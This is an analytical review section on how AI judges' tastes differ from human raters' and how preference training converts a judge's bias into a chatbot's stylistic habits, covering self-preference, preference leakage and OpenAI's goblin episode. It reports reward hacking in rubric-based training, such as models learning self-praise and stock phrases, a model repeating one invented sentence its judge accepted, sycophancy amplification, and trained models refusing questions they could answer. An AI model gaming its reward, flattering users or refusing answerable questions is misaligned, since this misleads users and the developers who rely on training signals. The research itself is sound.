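### Differences within each group

Human raters have quite different tastes. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares three collections of human verdicts. People tended to favour polite answers in two of them, PRISM and MultiPref, but voters on arena sites didn't. Arena voters also showed little preference for less harmful answers or for answers that raise ethical considerations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) analysed 5,000 users from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Most of those with a clear preference wanted expert, expansive, serious and well-structured answers,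 but a substantial share wanted the opposite.

Individual readers often disagree about which text is better. Among the seven story readers, one chose the reasoning model's story 36.7% of the time and another 80%. Any two of them picked the same story only 51.9% of the time. They cared about different qualities, and most were consistent about which ones mattered to them, so they weren't choosing carelessly. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that pairs of people agreed 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive.

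AI judges tend to agree with each other more than human raters do, but not always. In *MindTailor* (2026), three judges compared pairs of emotional-support replies, and any two judges agreed on 82% to 91% of the pairs that neither called a tie. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports 78% agreement between judges on subjective choices. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges from different developers split into rough clusters. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K3 agreed more with each other than with models from Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek.

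How closely an AI judge agrees with people can depend heavily on the judge chosen. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 matched the majority of three experts on 50.0% of samples, while a vote among three AI judges matched that majority on 69.2%. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 27 of the 54 judges tested reached a human level of agreement on items where people agreed closely with each other.

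With so much variation inside each group, the gap between people and AI judges in Wedgwood and colleagues' data could partly reflect people making more mistakes rather than having different tastes. Suppose everyone had the same taste, so that each pair had one answer that everyone would choose if they made no mistakes. If each AI judge picked that answer 90% of the time and each person 75% of the time, with independent mistakes, two judges would agree on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and a judge and a person on 70% (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). Wedgwood and colleagues found almost exactly these figures.

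Two such people would agree with each other on 62.5% of pairs, so the explanation depends on how consistent people are. *MindTailor* cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which people agreed with each other about 81% of the time when ties were left out. If that held for Wedgwood and colleagues' pairs, judges who shared people's taste would also agree with them about 81% of the time, and the observed 70% would suggest different tastes. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), the same 2023 study found that strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat, which would leave almost no gap between that rate and the rate at which people agreed with each other. Wedgwood and colleagues don't report how often people agree with each other on their pairs, but dropping questions with a correct answer probably lowered that rate.

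*LLMAdBench* helps separate AI judges' random errors from consistent differences between their taste and people's. If each judge's disagreements with people were random, a vote among eight judges should cancel many of them. But the vote did worse than a single small model trained on human preferences, so the judges must have been missing something about human taste that a model could learn. What they missed may have more to do with advertising than with style.

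Random mistakes pull a feature's effect towards zero but can't reverse it. Less consistent human choices might therefore partly explain the gap over answers about personal growth and resilience, which both groups tended to reject. They can't explain the gap over concreteness, because the judges favoured it and people leaned against it. All three judges favoured it, so for this feature the difference between the groups is larger than the differences among the judges. The human result is less certain because it pools votes from three datasets. LMArena voters and PRISM participants differ over politeness and ethics, and they may differ over concreteness too.

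## How a judge's taste becomes a model's style

AI judges favour concrete answers more than people do, but an outsider can use that difference only if training makes it show in how chatbots write. Training can turn a preference that barely shows in the verdicts into a habit that readers notice at once, but it can also leave no visible sign of a strong preference. The outcome depends a lot on how the model wrote before it was trained on the judge's verdicts.

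### From a slight taste to a habit

In reinforcement learning, the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point is β times a standard measure of drift, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the trained model often gives answers that the starting model would rarely have given. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as the price of moving away from the starting model. The ideal balance between reward and penalty has an exact solution, which DPO also aims for. *RLVF* (2024) gives it in this form:

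new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, e is about 2.718, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt sum to one.

Now take a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that have it, and let a be the bonus, meaning the extra reward an answer gets for having it. Assume that the feature is independent of the rest of the reward, so that answers with lists are otherwise no better or worse than answers without them. The rest of the reward then affects both groups equally and cancels out, which leaves:

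frequency after training = p·e^(a/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(a/β))

Training multiplies the odds of the feature by e^(a/β). With a/β = 2, the multiplier is about 7.4, so a feature in 1% of the starting model's answers ends up in about 7%, and one in 20% ends up in about 65%. A feature the starting model never produces stays at 0%, however much the judge likes it.

| Frequency before training | After, a/β = 1 | After, a/β = 2 | After, a/β = 4 |
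|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | nearly 100% |

A slight preference can be enough to make a/β = 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a bonus of a = 0.2 gives an answer a 55% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. If β is 0.1 (an invented figure), a/β is 2. A judge who picks the answer with the list 55 times in 100 could therefore move a model from using lists in a fifth of its answers to using them in two-thirds. Even the 52.4% preference for overused words that Juzek and Ward measured would, if real, multiply a word's odds by about 2.6 at the same β.

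*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the trained model would match the judge's preferences exactly only when β is 1 and the starting model is evenly split between the two kinds of answer. In that case, a 55% preference produces the feature in 55% of answers. If the starting model leans one way, that leaning carries over into the result. A smaller β exaggerates the judge's taste, and halving β squares the multiplier.

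As β approaches zero, the output concentrates on the best-rewarded answers among those the starting model could already give. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports some loss of variety in practice. When AI judges were used to train creative-writing models, the texts converged in style whether or not the judge reasoned before giving its verdict.

The formula doesn't depend on who the judge is. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) derives the same multiplier for a bias that comes from human raters. If an AI-judged model and a human-judged one have the same starting point and the same β, they differ only because the judges' bonuses differ, and training magnifies that difference. Wedgwood and colleagues' AI judges marked down answers framed around personal growth and resilience by at least seven percentage points more than people did. Those seven points are measured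 between an answer's chance of winning when it has the framing and its chance when its rival does. Against an otherwise equal answer without the framing, the extra penalty is therefore about half as large, 3.5 points off an even chance, or a difference in bonus of about 0.14. With β still at 0.1, a/β differs by 1.4, so the odds of using the framing would be roughly four times lower (e^1.4) in the model trained on AI verdicts. Measuring the gap between the judges takes thousands of comparisons, but the resulting gap between the models might be clear from a few hundred of their answers.

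That helps with inferring source from style, but an outsider usually doesn't know how common a feature was before preference training. A feature found in 7% of a chatbot's answers may have started at 1% and received a bonus of a/β = 2, or started at 7% and received no bonus. Some developers of open models publish the version from before preference training, which lets an outsider measure both frequencies and calculate a/β. This is rarely possible with commercial chatbots. Even a/β doesn't reveal a, the strength of the judge's taste, because a weak taste with a light penalty β can have the same effect as a strong taste with a heavy one.

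### When a feature comes with better or worse answers

Real features are seldom independent of the rest of the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the general rule in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a study of why models agree with users' false beliefs. Training makes a feature more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β), where r is now the whole reward, is higher among answers with the feature than among those without it. The size of the change also depends on p × (1 − p), so it shrinks toward zero when the starting model almost never or almost always produces the feature.

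Because the rule averages e^(r/β) and not the reward itself, a few excellent answers can outweigh many poor ones. Suppose every answer without a joke gets a reward of 0. Of the answers with a joke, nine in ten fall flat and get −β, and one in ten works and gets 5β. Jokes lower the average reward, yet training multiplies the odds of a joke by about 15, because the best answers all contain one. If the penalty were ten times heavier and the rewards stayed the same, the odds would fall slightly. So a chatbot that jokes a lot may have been trained by a judge who disliked most of its jokes, and a table of judges' average tastes is only a rough guide to the habits they would train.

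A judge can also strengthen a habit without favoring it in particular. Some of the judges in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) were versions of the model being trained. The shared part of their scores matched almost exactly the probability that the trained model already assigned to each answer, with correlations of 0.98 and 1.00. Rewarding probable answers makes the model's usual habits more frequent and its rare ones rarer. An outsider who saw those habits grow might mistakenly infer that the judge favors each one.

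### Biases that researchers planted

The formula describes the result of ideal training. Real training stops after a limited number of steps and learns only from the answers it samples. If it samples eight answers to each prompt, a feature found in 20% of the model's answers appears at least once for 83% of prompts, and one found in 1% of answers appears for about 8%. A feature found in one answer in 10,000 appears for fewer than one prompt in a thousand, so the judge may never get a chance to reward it.

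In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in the reward to see when a judge's bias becomes a model's habit. In their set-up, called CHERRL, one AI judge scored each answer against a rubric, from 0 to 1. A second AI judge checked only for a chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was there. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, in eight settings that combined two kinds of task with four planted preferences.

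They dated the start of a habit to the step at which the total reward had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had also become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often.

| Planted preference | Instruction-following tasks | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | Step 116 | Step 91 |
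| Warm or polite phrases | No habit | Step 68 |
| A fixed three-part structure | Step 301 | No habit |
| Praise for its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |

Six of the eight settings produced the habit. The model favoured "empower" and related words in the instruction-following tasks, and learned to close health answers with phrases like "feel free to ask". The starting step is more certain for some habits than for others. Depending on the thresholds, the three-part structure began between steps 301 and 443, while the favoured phrases in the health answers began between steps 91 and 95.

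Wang and colleagues explain the timing by whether the feature tended to occur in successful answers. Over the first 60 steps, before any habit had formed, they compared the odds of finding the feature in answers that did the task well and in answers that didn't. A ratio of 1 means no connection. Self-praise, which other researchers have also seen in training with rubrics, had ratios of only 0.53 and 0.57 and appeared last in both kinds of task. The warm phrases in health answers had a ratio of 1.02 and appeared first. The ordinary reward for doing the task well also reinforces any feature that accompanies good answers, which gives the bonus more examples to reward. When a feature accompanies bad answers, the two rewards conflict.

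This is based on six habits, three for each kind of task. Within each kind, habits with higher ratios always started earlier. This would happen by chance in both kinds about once in 36 tries, which is suggestive, but more settings would help.

For the two settings without a habit, Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare for the model to produce by chance in the training time available. Polite closings are unusual in instruction-following tasks, as are rigid three-part layouts in answers about health. The researchers didn't test this explanation by training for longer or by making the features more common at the start, but the sampling arithmetic supports it.

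The habits appeared earlier when the bonus was larger. The favoured phrases in health answers began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. But once the three-part structure had reached 20% of high-scoring answers, it took about 140 steps to reach 30% whatever the bonus, probably because Qwen3-4B has trouble writing it. When Wang and colleagues asked the model for each feature directly, it produced the structure 66% of the time and the other three at least 95% of the time. So the strength of a stylistic mark can depend on the trained model's abilities as well as the judge's preferences.

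All these bonuses are large. Even 0.3 is almost a third of the rubric score's range, far more than most differences between human and AI tastes would change a score. CHERRL is therefore better evidence of which biases a model picks up first than of how slight a bias it can pick up. *QUBRIC* (2026) gives a small example of a bias that nobody planted. It changed only the AI judge and kept the prompts, rubrics and starting model the same. A judge from Anthropic's Sonnet line gave higher rewards to longer answers, and more of the resulting model's answers ran into the length limit. Both judges were AIs, so the comparison shows a judge's taste reaching the trained model but not what human raters would have done.

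### What carries over to new questions

Outsiders rarely see a chatbot answer the prompts it trained on. They see answers to their own questions, and a judge's verdict on one answer doesn't necessarily affect how the model answers a different question. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied 814 training runs to see what carries over.

Yue and Vance trained two open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. In each run, they trained a model on 750 questions and then tested it on about 750 others. The grader was an answer key in some runs and an AI judge in others. In a third group of runs, Yue and Vance chose which mistakes the grader would make.

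A judge's verdicts on single answers barely carried over to new questions. When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the model often memorised it for that question. On the training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from the models they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

The form of an answer carried over to new questions much better. One of the artificial graders accepted all correct answers and also most wrong ones that were at least five words long. In all eight runs, answers to new questions also got longer, by about two-thirds as much as answers to the training questions. A real judge could have the same effect. After training with a judge from Ai2's OLMo family, Llama answered one set of questions in full sentences, about twice as long as before, although the prompt told it to reply with only a few words.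 Yue and Vance's explanation is that form doesn't depend on the question, so a model that has learned to write long answers can do so on any subject, whereas a memorised wrong answer about one film is useless for the next.

In the most extreme case, a smaller model trained without the drift penalty answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

Yue and Vance found that a judge's doubts about a whole kind of question also carry over to the model. Their main example is the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. The training questions included twelve of these that Llama could answer correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve answers, and after training Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know",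 Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the ones it had refused, which shows that it still knew most of them.

The judge had also rated these answers as probably correct. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but Yue and Vance had set it to accept only answers it rated above 98%. With the same judge at its ordinary threshold of 50%, the trained model didn't refuse to name any of these capitals. An outsider might attribute the refusals to the judge's caution, but they came from a threshold the developer chose.

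To test whether the twelve verdicts were responsible, the researchers built a fixed set of verdicts and changed only those twelve. Llama refused to name 5% of the former-state capitals it had known when all twelve answers were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. No AI judge was used in those training runs, so the same verdicts from a human rater would presumably have had the same effect.

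The trained models sometimes refused to answer more often than their judges had rejected correct answers, and sometimes far less often. At the strict setting, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama model it trained refused 89% of the first group and only 5% of the second. This makes it harder to estimate the share of AI feedback from the strength of a mark, because a mark that behaves like this jumps instead of growing in proportion to that share.

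These answers were all a few words long and came from fairly small models. Yue and Vance didn't test open-ended writing, where headings, tone and caveats matter most. The drift penalty was also important to their results, because without it between 22% and 94% of the models' answers to new questions changed. The finding on length is still the most relevant to style, because a model can add length, like a heading or a stock phrase, to almost any answer.

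### The goblins

The best-documented case in a released chatbot is ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin". After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and a researcher who had noticed odd creatures in its metaphors asked that the investigation cover them too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. For a rare word, the larger rise requires an a/β of only about 1, half the figure in the worked example.

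Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Part of the reason was its system prompt, which told the model to be playful with language.

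OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. A neutral reward would do that in about half of them. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the bonus, so nobody outside the company can check this case against the formula.

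OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of the creatures rose under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. That is roughly what the formula would predict for a word this rare if the bonus had applied everywhere. Yue and Vance saw form spread to new questions of the same type, while here it spread to a setting where OpenAI had never applied the reward.

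OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Answers from reinforcement learning, including some that mentioned goblins, went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, so the next model started out mentioning goblins more often than the last. Such a loop can turn a rare habit into a common one. If each round multiplies a feature's odds by 7.4, and drift is measured from the latest model, a habit in 1% of answers reaches 7% after one round, 36% after two and 80% after three. An outsider who sees only the last model might suspect that the judge had an extreme preference, even though three rounds of a mild preference produced the result.

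OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered the Nerdy option. In Codex, OpenAI suppressed the habit with an instruction, reprinted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that bans goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request. Someone studying GPT-5.5 could therefore have found traces of the abolished reward in ChatGPT but might well have found none in Codex.

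OpenAI had the training records and traced the habit to one reward signal, but readers of its post can't tell whether the feedback was human or AI because OpenAI never says who or what supplied the reward. It could have come from a language model that scored answers against a description of the personality, which would have been cheap and easy to set up. It could equally have come from a reward model fitted to the choices of human raters who liked occasional mentions of goblins.

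## Preference for the judge's own style

A language model that judges answers also writes them, in a style that a classifier can recognise. If the judge overrates answers in its own style, a chatbot trained on its verdicts could come to write like it. This resemblance would be unusually good evidence of AI feedback, because a large group of human raters has no single style to pass on. But it would arise this way only if the judge favours its own style for reasons other than quality, and if its verdicts alone can move another model towards that style.

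### Self-preference and its rivals

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own text, or text from related models, higher than the quality warrants. A strong model that picks its own answer over a weak model's may be choosing the better answer. It may also favor text that it can easily predict, whoever wrote it, or machine-written text in general, including text from unrelated models. Researchers measure predictability by perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the words that actually come next.

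These explanations imply different effects on a trained chatbot. A judge that only recognises quality should make the chatbot's answers better without making them resemble the judge's own. A preference for predictable text should make them more conventional, and many judges would probably have this same effect, since language models are trained on much the same text. A preference for machine-written text might change little, because both answers in a training pair usually come from a model. Only self-preference in the strict sense would give the chatbot a particular judge's style.

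The first studies to demonstrate self-preference suggested different causes. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested judges on summaries of news articles and found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) attributed the preference to familiarity, because judges favoured text with lower perplexity. If familiarity fully explains the preference, a judge should favour another model's text just as much when it is equally predictable. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises both studies.

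*AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models prefer machine-written text by showing them two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by GPT-4, and asking which product to recommend. GPT-4 chose its own description 87% or 88% of the time, depending on the prompt used to generate the description. Mixtral-8x22B chose GPT-4's description even more often, 95% or 96% of the time, so GPT-4's preference may not be specific to its own writing. Human research assistants chose GPT-4's description in only 28% of 214 comparisons. With abstracts of scientific papers, the research assistants chose GPT-4's version 60% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 77% of the time, so better writing may partly explain GPT-4's preference there.

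### Taking quality out of the comparison

To separate self-preference from good judgement, researchers need an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of three other AI models. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, while Llama picked Qwen's answers 50% of the time. The difference suggests that at least one of them favoured its own answers. The three outside models picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen, if anything, underrated its own work. The outside models agreed with people on 74 of 100 sampled pairs, which is respectable, but they may have biases too.

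A weak judge can also look biased when it is only guessing. To test for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions on which the judge's own answer should have lost, and replaced that answer with another model's losing answer. If the judge favors the two answers equally, its support for its own answer doesn't depend on who wrote it. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5 judges on general requests.

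| Size of judge (billions of parameters) | Average probability of choosing its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | +11.9 |

Chen and colleagues concluded from the same collection of answers that larger models have less self-preference, and the middle column seems to support this. The last column suggests the reverse. The smallest judge chose almost at random and treated both losing answers alike, while the largest supported its own losing answer about twice as much as the substitute. However, the two answers were matched only in that both deserved to lose. A large model's answers may have lost narrowly and the substitutes badly, in which case some of the extra support for its own answers still reflects quality.

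About half of the earlier results that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined lost statistical significance under this control. Their headline figure, 89.6%, is harder to use because the abstract and the introduction define it differently.

Some of the self-preference that remains has little to do with style. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether code would pass tests whose results the researchers already knew. On tests the code had failed, GPT-5 wrongly marked its own code as passing about 20 times as often as unrelated models' code. Most likely, a model that misreads a problem when writing the code misreads it the same way when judging. A chatbot trained on such verdicts might learn the same misreadings, but they wouldn't show in its prose.

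Chae and colleagues tested for self-preference using selections instead of prose. Ten models each repeatedly picked 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored all the selections, including their own, without being told which model had made them. A simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. On a seven-point scale, GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than other models' selections, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that each put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

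Self-preference vanished when there was no style to recognise, which fits the idea that it works through style. Chen and colleagues' results also fit this idea. When another model rewrote both answers in one shared style, the self-preference of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But the judges in the story experiment differed a good deal from one another, so an average near zero doesn't mean each was neutral. The experiment also had no matching test with prose.

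### Students of the judge's text

People most naturally cite *Preference Leakage* for the claim that AI judges favour chatbots related to them. In the study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a separate copy of a small model to imitate each set of answers, and had the three large models judge the copies against each other.

For example, in the contest between GPT-4o's student and Gemini's, GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1% of the wins, while Gemini gave that student only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure exceeds the average of the two, 45.95%, by 9.15 points, or 19.9% of the average. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% of the wins, while GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, so Gemini's figure exceeds their average by 16.9%. The preference leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

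Both excesses come from the same disagreement between two judges, so the score can't show which judge is biased. A neutral GPT-4o and a heavily biased Gemini could produce the same score as two moderately biased judges. Across both kinds of student, the average scores were between 16.4% and 27.9% when Gemini was one of the judges, but −0.1% and 1.7% when the judges were GPT-4o and Llama. Three annotators provided the missing human rate by comparing the students' answers on 100 questions. Relative to that rate, Gemini favoured its own students the most and Llama favoured its own the least.

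The study distinguishes three relationships between the model that wrote the training text and the judge: they are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family. The researchers tested these relationships and different learning methods with GPT-4o, Gemini and a student based on Mistral-7B.

| What the student learned from | Average preference leakage score |
|---|---|
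| Text by the judge itself | 23.6% |
| Text by a model that had imitated the judge's text | 19.3% and 22.3% |
| Text by a model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| Text by a model from the judge's family but another series | 2.8% |
| The judge's choices between pairs of answers, through DPO | 5.2% |
| Four of the judge's answers shown in the prompt, with no training | −2.7% |

Almost all of this evidence concerns imitation. A student model that copies 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers picks up GPT-4o's style directly, without any scoring. Judges that like the result are reacting to the teacher's style, which an outsider can also try to trace from the student's text. The judges didn't need to know whose student they were reading, since they did no better than guessing when asked to pick out their own students' answers.

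The DPO result comes closest to AI feedback as defined here, because the student learned first from human-written examples and then from the judge's choices. Its score of 5.2% is less than a quarter of the figure for imitation, and it comes from one pair of judges. Rewording the judging prompt moved another pair's score from −1.5% to 4.5%, a shift about as large as the DPO score itself. Even if the 5.2% were reliable, it would show only that a judge prefers a model trained on its choices, which is expected if the training worked. A judge that writes long answers might still prefer short ones, and its students would then score well by writing differently from the judge.

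The researchers also tested which features mattered by having another model rewrite the students' answers. Neutralising style cut the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, neutralising format cut it to 9.8%, and changing the wording cut it to 11.2%. The three reductions add up to more than the original score, so they must overlap, probably because any rewriting by a single model makes the students sound more alike.

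### Reward models and familiar styles

A reward model outputs a number and has no prose style of its own, but it can still favour the style of a model that does write. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured this in five reward models. They needed to separate a liking for one model's style from a liking for predictable text, so they used ten language models and calculated how surprising each answer was to each of them:

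familiarity to model M = median surprise for the other nine models − surprise for M

Surprise here is the negative log-probability of the answer, divided by its length in bytes. A cliché has low surprise for all ten models, so its familiarity to any one of them is near zero. An answer that has low surprise only for Qwen has high familiarity to Qwen. If a reward model's scores rise with familiarity to Qwen, it is rewarding something specific to Qwen's way of writing.

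All five reward models showed such links, but most were weak. The correlations had an average size of 0.08 to 0.12, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how the rewards ranked the answers. For some individual language models, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation. Some of these correlations were negative, meaning the reward model penalised that style.

Each correlation covers 4,800 answers to 2,400 different prompts, whereas preference training compares answers to the same prompt. If recipes score as especially natural under Qwen and a reward model scores all recipes highly, the two scores will correlate even if the reward model never favors one recipe over another for sounding like Qwen. The effect on training could therefore be smaller than the correlations suggest.

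Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models learn these preferences from the models whose answers fill the preference datasets. If so, human feedback could also make a chatbot sound like a language model that never judged its answers. For example, if people often prefer one model's answers because they are accurate, a reward model trained on those choices may also learn to reward that model's phrasing.

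### Which judge overrates the chatbot?

An outsider could look for the judge by having several AI judges and a group of people score the same answers. Some judges are generous to everyone, so the useful figure is how much more a judge overrates this chatbot than it overrates comparable ones:

excess = (judge's rating − human rating) for this chatbot − the average of that gap for comparable chatbots

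Suppose people prefer the chatbot's answers to a fixed set of rival answers 50% of the time, judge A 62% and judge B 55% (invented figures). If A's rate is usually 3 points above the human rate and B's is usually 5 points above, A has an excess of 9 points and B has none, so A is the suspected source of the chatbot's feedback. A model trained on A's verdicts should do well with A even if it doesn't write like A.

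Wedgwood and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.1 favours OpenAI's answers by 12 points more than people do is a result of this kind, although it identifies a company's models, not the judge that trained them. Pombal and colleagues come close to the full calculation. On 5,000 medical conversations, they compared how often each judge wrongly gave favourable verdicts to its own answers and to those of unrelated models, using a majority vote of five AI judges in place of people. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, but Claude Haiku 4.5's was 0.90 and Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.71, so those two made this error less often for their own answers. Maverick was one of the five voters, which tends to hide self-preference, so its true ratio may be higher. Still, an outsider who assumes that every judge overrates text like its own will sometimes identify the wrong judge.

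Imitation is the bigger problem. Suppose a large excess from A turns up in 50% of the chatbots that A judged, in 60% of those that A didn't judge but that learned from its text, and in 5% of all others. If a third of the chatbots that A didn't judge learned from its text, about 23% of the chatbots it didn't judge will show the excess, and the likelihood ratio will be only about 2. If none of them learned from its text, the ratio will be 10. These figures are invented, but the scores of 23.6% for imitation and 5.2% for verdicts suggest that imitation could well be the stronger cause. The test is therefore useful mainly when the outsider can rule out that the chatbot learned from A's text.

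### Copies, panels and relatives

A developer may use a copy of the chatbot as its judge. The copy may well overrate the chatbot before any training, so only an increase counts as evidence, and measuring one takes the version from before preference training. The style won't move towards anyone else's either. Suppose the copy's reward for an answer is c times the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. Putting this reward into the formula for ideal training gives:

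new probability = (old probability)^(1 + c/β) / Z

With c/β = 1, training squares the model's probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. If the model gave one of two possible answers 70% of the time and the other 30% before training, it now gives the first 84% of the time, so the answers it already favored become more common.

Other causes also strengthen a model's usual habits. Lowering the temperature setting does so without any training, by making the model choose its likelier words more often. Training can also have this effect without a judge, as when Yue and Vance rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples from before the training agreed on.

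Using a panel of judges should weaken the influence of each judge's own style. Suppose judge A alone would give a feature of its own style a bonus of a/β = 2, enough to take it from 20% of answers to 65%. If the developer averages A's scores with those of four other judges that neither reward nor penalize the feature, the bonus falls to 0.4 and the feature reaches only 27%. If all five judges give the same bonus, the feature still reaches 65%. A chatbot trained by a panel may therefore show signs of AI judges in general without revealing which models they were. However, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five model families reduced self-preference without removing it.

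Similarities between related models also make the judge harder to identify. *Preference Leakage* measured a score of 8.9% when the judge and the author of the training text were different models from the same series, so several models in a family may overrate the same chatbot. At best, the outsider learns which family the judge came from. In many cases the chatbot belongs to that family too, because developers often have their own models at hand as judges. Other models in the family might then overrate the chatbot whether its feedback came from humans or an AI.

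### Can verdicts alone pass on a style?

Two experiments show that a judge can pass on traits through its verdicts alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, small models wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. A judge told to love a particular animal, such as elephants, scored each list by how probable the judge found it. The trained model never saw any text written by the judge, and the rules for the lists excluded the animals' names. After 80 training steps, the researchers compared the model with a second copy whose judge loved a different animal. In 17 of the 46 usable versions of the experiment, the trained model's preference had clearly moved towards its judge's animal.

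The effect was small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, apparently because such a judge's preference showed up in different lists. This matters because a judge from another family is the kind whose style an outsider could hope to recognise.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found a similar effect using labels that gave only a winner and a loser for each pair of number lists. The judge and the trained model were both copies of Qwen2.5-7B. Training on the labels moved the model towards the judge's favourite animal, and training with winners and losers swapped moved it away. The labels came from the difference between a judge with the favourite animal and a neutral judge, which is a much purer signal than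 an ordinary verdict. In the design of *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, this kind of subtraction would remove at least 96% of the judge's effect.

No published study seems to have shown that scoring alone, without any of the judge's text, makes a model write more like its judge. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers deliberately gave the judges their preferences, such as a fondness for elephants. The paper also reports transfer from judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, which is closer to style, but those preferences were also given to the judges and weren't their own way of writing.

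The experiment would be fairly simple with open models. Researchers could train three copies of one starting model, two on verdicts from unrelated AI judges and one on verdicts from people, using only answers the starting model had written. They could then use Fein and colleagues' familiarity measure to test whether each AI-trained copy's new answers had become more natural to its own judge than to the other. The copy trained on human verdicts is an essential control. If its answers moved towards one of the AI judges by the same amount, the resemblance would not be evidence of AI feedback.

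## Rubric-shaped structure

An AI judge can also leave a mark that has nothing to do with how it writes. If it scores answers against a rubric, the chatbot may learn to write answers that are easy to tick off, item by item. An outsider can look for this by counting four features:

- passages that each deal with one point a grader would be likely to check
- headings that repeat words from the request
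- points that the user didn't ask for
- statements that the answer meets the requirements, such as "This plan covers all three of your constraints"

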